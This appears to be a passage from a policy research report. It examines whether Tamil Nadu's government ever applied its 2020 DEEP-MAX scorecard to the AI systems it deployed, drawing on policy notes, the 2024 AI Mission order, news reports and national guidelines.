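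The state is still buying AI systems. The Tamil Nadu Startup and Innovation Mission, a state agency, invited firms to design, build and maintain "multiple IT and AI solutions" (*Empanelment of IT and AI Firms to Support StartupTN*, 2026). If officials still follow the 2020 guidelines, the evaluation papers for those systems should contain DEEP-MAX scores.

India's Comptroller and Auditor General (CAG) audited the state's online tendering in *Performance Audit on Implementation of eProcurement system in Tamil Nadu* (2023), which covers matters such as software faults, the time tenders take and the evaluation of bids. An audit of the tendering system is unlikely to discuss AI scores, so it cannot settle whether the scorecard has been used. Other audit reports remain to be checked, as do replies under the Right to Information Act, which lets citizens ask for government records. The most direct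 way to find out would be to request completed scorecards, CEET's advice to departments and the monitoring committee's minutes.

### The IT department's annual notes

Each year the IT department gives the Legislative Assembly a policy note about its work. The AI sections of the notes for 2023–24, 2024–25 and 2025–26 describe systems and plans but do not mention the DEEP-MAX scorecard or any scores from it.

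The department reports other kinds of checking, sometimes in great detail. According to the Government of Tamil Nadu's *Policy Note 2025-2026* (2025), outside auditors had inspected 24,801 of a planned 26,311 operators of e-Sevai centres, the local offices where people apply for certificates and other services. They checked whether each centre had a signboard, a webcam and a list of charges. Since the department reports checks in this much detail, it would probably have mentioned a programme for scoring AI if it had one.

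TNeGA also runs a portal where departments report on their computer systems. The 2025–26 note lists what TNeGA reviews there, including security audits, hosting and maintenance contracts. AI evaluations are not on the list, though they would fit easily there.

The 2021–22 note, published about a year after the policy, lists nine tasks for CEET, the unit that departments were supposed to consult before buying AI. They include training officials, building prototypes and writing research papers. The task closest to scoring is to define and promote "best practices and standards followed across the globe". None of the nine involves evaluating a system that another department wants to buy.

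The 2025–26 note describes TNeGA as the body that "implements e-Governance, AI Data & Blockchain policies". This is the closest the notes come to an official statement that the AI policy was in operation, but it is not accompanied by an example of an evaluation. The same note does give figures for blockchain, reporting that Nambikkai Inaiyam, the statewide blockchain, held more than 350,000 certificates and 3.6 million registered documents.

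Neither the 2024–25 note nor the 2025–26 note mentions the ACTS ledger for AI scores in its account of Nambikkai Inaiyam. The later note lists planned functions, such as asset management and "track and trace", but not a register of AI scores. The notes' AI sections also don't report any standard test data or any meeting of the monitoring committee.

The notes are imperfect evidence because they exist partly to show the department's work in a good light and they repeat old text. For example, the notes for 2023–24 and 2024–25 both state that the cataract app had detected 20,000 patients "so far". The note for 2022–23 also needs checking before anyone could say that the scorecard is absent from the whole series.

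### The systems already in use

Misra and Gupta name four kinds of AI system that Tamil Nadu had deployed. The table adds what the 2023–24 and 2024–25 notes report about each, and some of the facts an assessor would need that are missing from the notes.

| System | Reported use | Missing facts |
|---|---|---|
| Cataract-screening app (e-Paarvai) | Available across the state by 2023, with 20,000 patients detected and referred to district hospitals | How many cataracts it misses, and whether this varies by age, district or phone |
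| Tamil chatbots | A chatbot planned in 2023 for the state's main website, to answer questions about schemes and services | How well it understands dialects, and what happens to people's questions |
| Pest and disease identification | In the Uzhavan farming app by 2023, with expert advice from the agriculture department | Accuracy by crop and district |
| Face-recognition attendance | A trial with 1,000 health workers in 2023, and about 7,000 staff in various departments by 2024 | Error rates by sex and skin tone, and how long departments keep the data |

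The cataract figure shows that people used the app, but not how well it works, because a count of detected cases leaves out everyone the app wrongly cleared. This matters because Misra and Gupta expect much of the screening to be done by volunteers and high-school students, who could not be relied on to notice a cataract that the app had missed.

Some of the systems are hard to trace from one document to the next. Misra and Gupta place face-recognition attendance in the education sector, whereas both notes describe an app for staff, so these may be two different systems. Misra and Gupta also credit the state with pioneering Tamil chatbots but do not name one. Farmers had the pest tool in 2023, but the 2024–25 note leaves it out of a list of TNeGA's existing AI applications. That list includes two newer tools. One screens photographs of the mouth for leucoplakia, white patches that can precede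 cancer, and the other matches people's names across databases in Tamil and English. The name-matching tool uses "a scoring based system", but those scores measure how similar two names are, not how the tool rates on DEEP-MAX.

Misra and Gupta's chapter has no publication date, but it mentions GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, so it must date from at least two and a half years after the policy.

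The chapter is the most telling single piece of evidence because Misra had a part in both the scorecard and the policy. He and Gupta praise the four systems and recommend DEEP-MAX a few pages later, but never connect the two. If any system had been scored, it would have been the obvious example to give. They suggest starting with binary scores, which the state could have done in 2020, and treat standard test data as a future development. However, the chapter is a general overview that may leave things out, and it cannot show what happened after it was written.

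The list of parameters had not been settled either. In place of X, which covers performance across geographies and societies, Misra and Gupta list "Digital Divide and Data Deficit". An app that works equally well everywhere could score well on the first parameter and badly on the second if poor households have no phones to run it on. Anyone who does find a score would need to check which version the assessor used.

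The state may also have a much larger system that needed a score. The 2025–26 note describes two schemes similar to the scholarship scheme that Misra imagined in 2019. Pudhumai Penn, for young women, and Tamizh Pudhalvan, for young men, pay 1,000 rupees a month to students who attended government or aided schools. Together they had reached 914,402 students by March 2025. The schemes check eligibility automatically, "using predictive analytics" on school, examination and university databases, and rejected students can appeal.

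The note does not explain what the predictive analytics are, and they may be only simple matching rules. If they involve machine learning, the system makes decisions about far more people than the cataract app does, and a wrong rejection costs a student 12,000 rupees a year. Equity and privacy scores would be especially useful here, but the note gives neither. The right to appeal is a safeguard.

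### The claim that the policy "operationalises" scoring

The strongest statement that Tamil Nadu uses the scorecard is in *Artificial Intelligence and Ethics*, a National e-Governance Division (NeGD) blog post written after August 2025. The post claims that the state's policy "operationalises evaluation through TAM-DEF/DEEP-MAX-style scoring", along with procurement guidance and a monitoring committee. It names no system, score or department, and a disclaimer states that the views are those of its authors and not necessarily NeGD's.

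All the features the post describes are in the 2020 policy, but the post's footnote leads to G.O. No. 25 of 9 October 2024. In that order, the Government of Tamil Nadu's *Formulation of Tamil Nadu Artificial Intelligence Mission Document* (2024), the state approved 139.3 million rupees for a two-year AI Mission and attached TNeGA's 46-page proposal. Neither the order nor the parts of the proposal that set the mission's objectives, tasks, staffing and budget mention DEEP-MAX, TAM-DEF or the 2020 policy. The proposal opens with background on AI in general and in India, but even a reference to the 2020 policy there would not oblige anyone to score a system. The footnote therefore does not support the claim.

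The order is evidence of how TNeGA planned to work in 2024. The largest item in the budget was 80 million rupees for software from outside developers. The budget also included 32 million for infrastructure, 19.3 million for staff and 8 million for events and training, but no separate money for test data or for evaluating systems.

The proposal also lists the stages of a trial project: setting objectives, preparing data, choosing and training a model, designing the interface, testing performance and connecting the result to existing systems. The list does not include an ethics or privacy assessment. TNeGA would choose contractors mainly on their record of successful AI projects and the size of those projects.

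TNeGA planned one general check. An in-house team of eight would act as "a QC or Review / acceptance team" for applications built by companies or other departments. The team could have used DEEP-MAX scores in these reviews, but the proposal includes no criteria for accepting or refusing an application. The same eight people were also to build trial systems and handle urgent government requests, so they might not have had much time for reviews.

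Several of the twelve proposed uses were sensitive, including analysing crime records, looking for patterns in food-ration transactions and predicting which families would benefit from welfare programmes. Elsewhere, the proposal recommends predictive policing to send officers to high-risk areas, which is close to the example Misra used in 2019 to illustrate unfairness.

The mission was also to "establish guidelines and regulations" on bias, transparency, accountability and privacy, drawing on Indian and global practice. The state had already had a policy on these subjects for four years, written by TNeGA. By 2024 the agency probably no longer treated DEEP-MAX as its working method, if it ever had. It is less likely, but possible, that officials took the scorecard for granted and saw no need to repeat it. TNeGA's head had to send the government regular progress reports on the mission, which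 might show which explanation is right.

### Other states and researchers

NeGD's post also summarises AI initiatives in six other states: Karnataka, Telangana, Maharashtra, Odisha, Uttar Pradesh and Andhra Pradesh. Most of the summaries are about data, computing power, skills and farming. The post does not describe any of the six as using DEEP-MAX, but summaries of a sentence or two could easily leave out a rating tool. States are still writing new policies, such as the Government of Goa's draft *Goa Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy 2026* (2026), and these would also need checking before anyone could rule out that the idea had spread.

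Among researchers, the clearest later use of the scorecard is by Misra, who invented it, and Gupta. Finding out whether anyone independent has used it would require checking the works that cite the 2019 paper. Most of them probably cite it for other reasons, because the paper has 35 authors and covers many subjects.

### The 2026 government and the national guidelines

Tamil Nadu's politicians were talking about a new AI policy before the AI Mission began. The Hindu reported in *State to unveil AI, Deep Tech policy, look at Deep Tech Fund* that Palanivel Thiaga Rajan, then the IT minister, promised in July 2024 that policies on AI and "deep tech" would come soon, though his promise did not cancel the old AI policy.

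The Tamilaga Vettri Kazhagam (TVK) party formed the state's government in 2026, and AI now comes first in the name of the Artificial Intelligence, Information Technology and Digital Services department. In May, *Tamil Nadu steps up AI ambitions with Tamil-language model plans* (Shivakumar, 2026) reported that the department's secretary, Pradeep Yadav, had talked about developing Tamil language models, buying graphics processors and working with overseas universities. Better Tamil data sets could help with a diversity test, but Yadav's reported aim was to build AI tools and public digital services.

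The minister, Dr Kumar R., later presented the department's 2026–27 policy note to the Assembly. The Deccan Chronicle reported the note's priorities as AI, digital governance, cybersecurity, fast internet, deep-tech innovation and jobs. The note also proposes a state-owned company, Tamil Nadu AI Vision, which, according to DT Next, would sell computing services, take on AI projects and buy stakes in project companies.

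These reports contain no sign that the new government has kept, replaced or revoked the scorecard. Newspapers leave out most of a policy note, so the full text might show whether it has. The 2020 policy covers state-owned companies and joint ventures, so unless the government has withdrawn it, the proposed company, Tamil Nadu AI Vision, should score any AI system it buys. This gives the government a practical reason to decide whether to keep the scorecard.

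The central government has taken a different approach. Its IT ministry's guidance has four parts, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster: seven broad principles, recommendations under six headings, an action plan, and practical dos and don'ts for companies and regulators. The seven principles are separate from DEEP-MAX's seven parameters. They guide design and oversight, and nothing in the firm's summary suggests that officials must score systems on them. On that description, the guidance neither adopts the scorecard nor directly replaces it.

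National programmes could still provide some of what the scorecard lacks. In March 2025 the government told the Rajya Sabha (2025), the upper house of Parliament, that it had selected eight responsible AI projects, covering subjects including bias reduction, privacy tools and ways to audit algorithms. NeGD's post recommends public benchmarks that report how well AI works for different languages and communities. A Tamil Nadu department could base a diversity score on such a benchmark without waiting for TNeGA to create its own test data.
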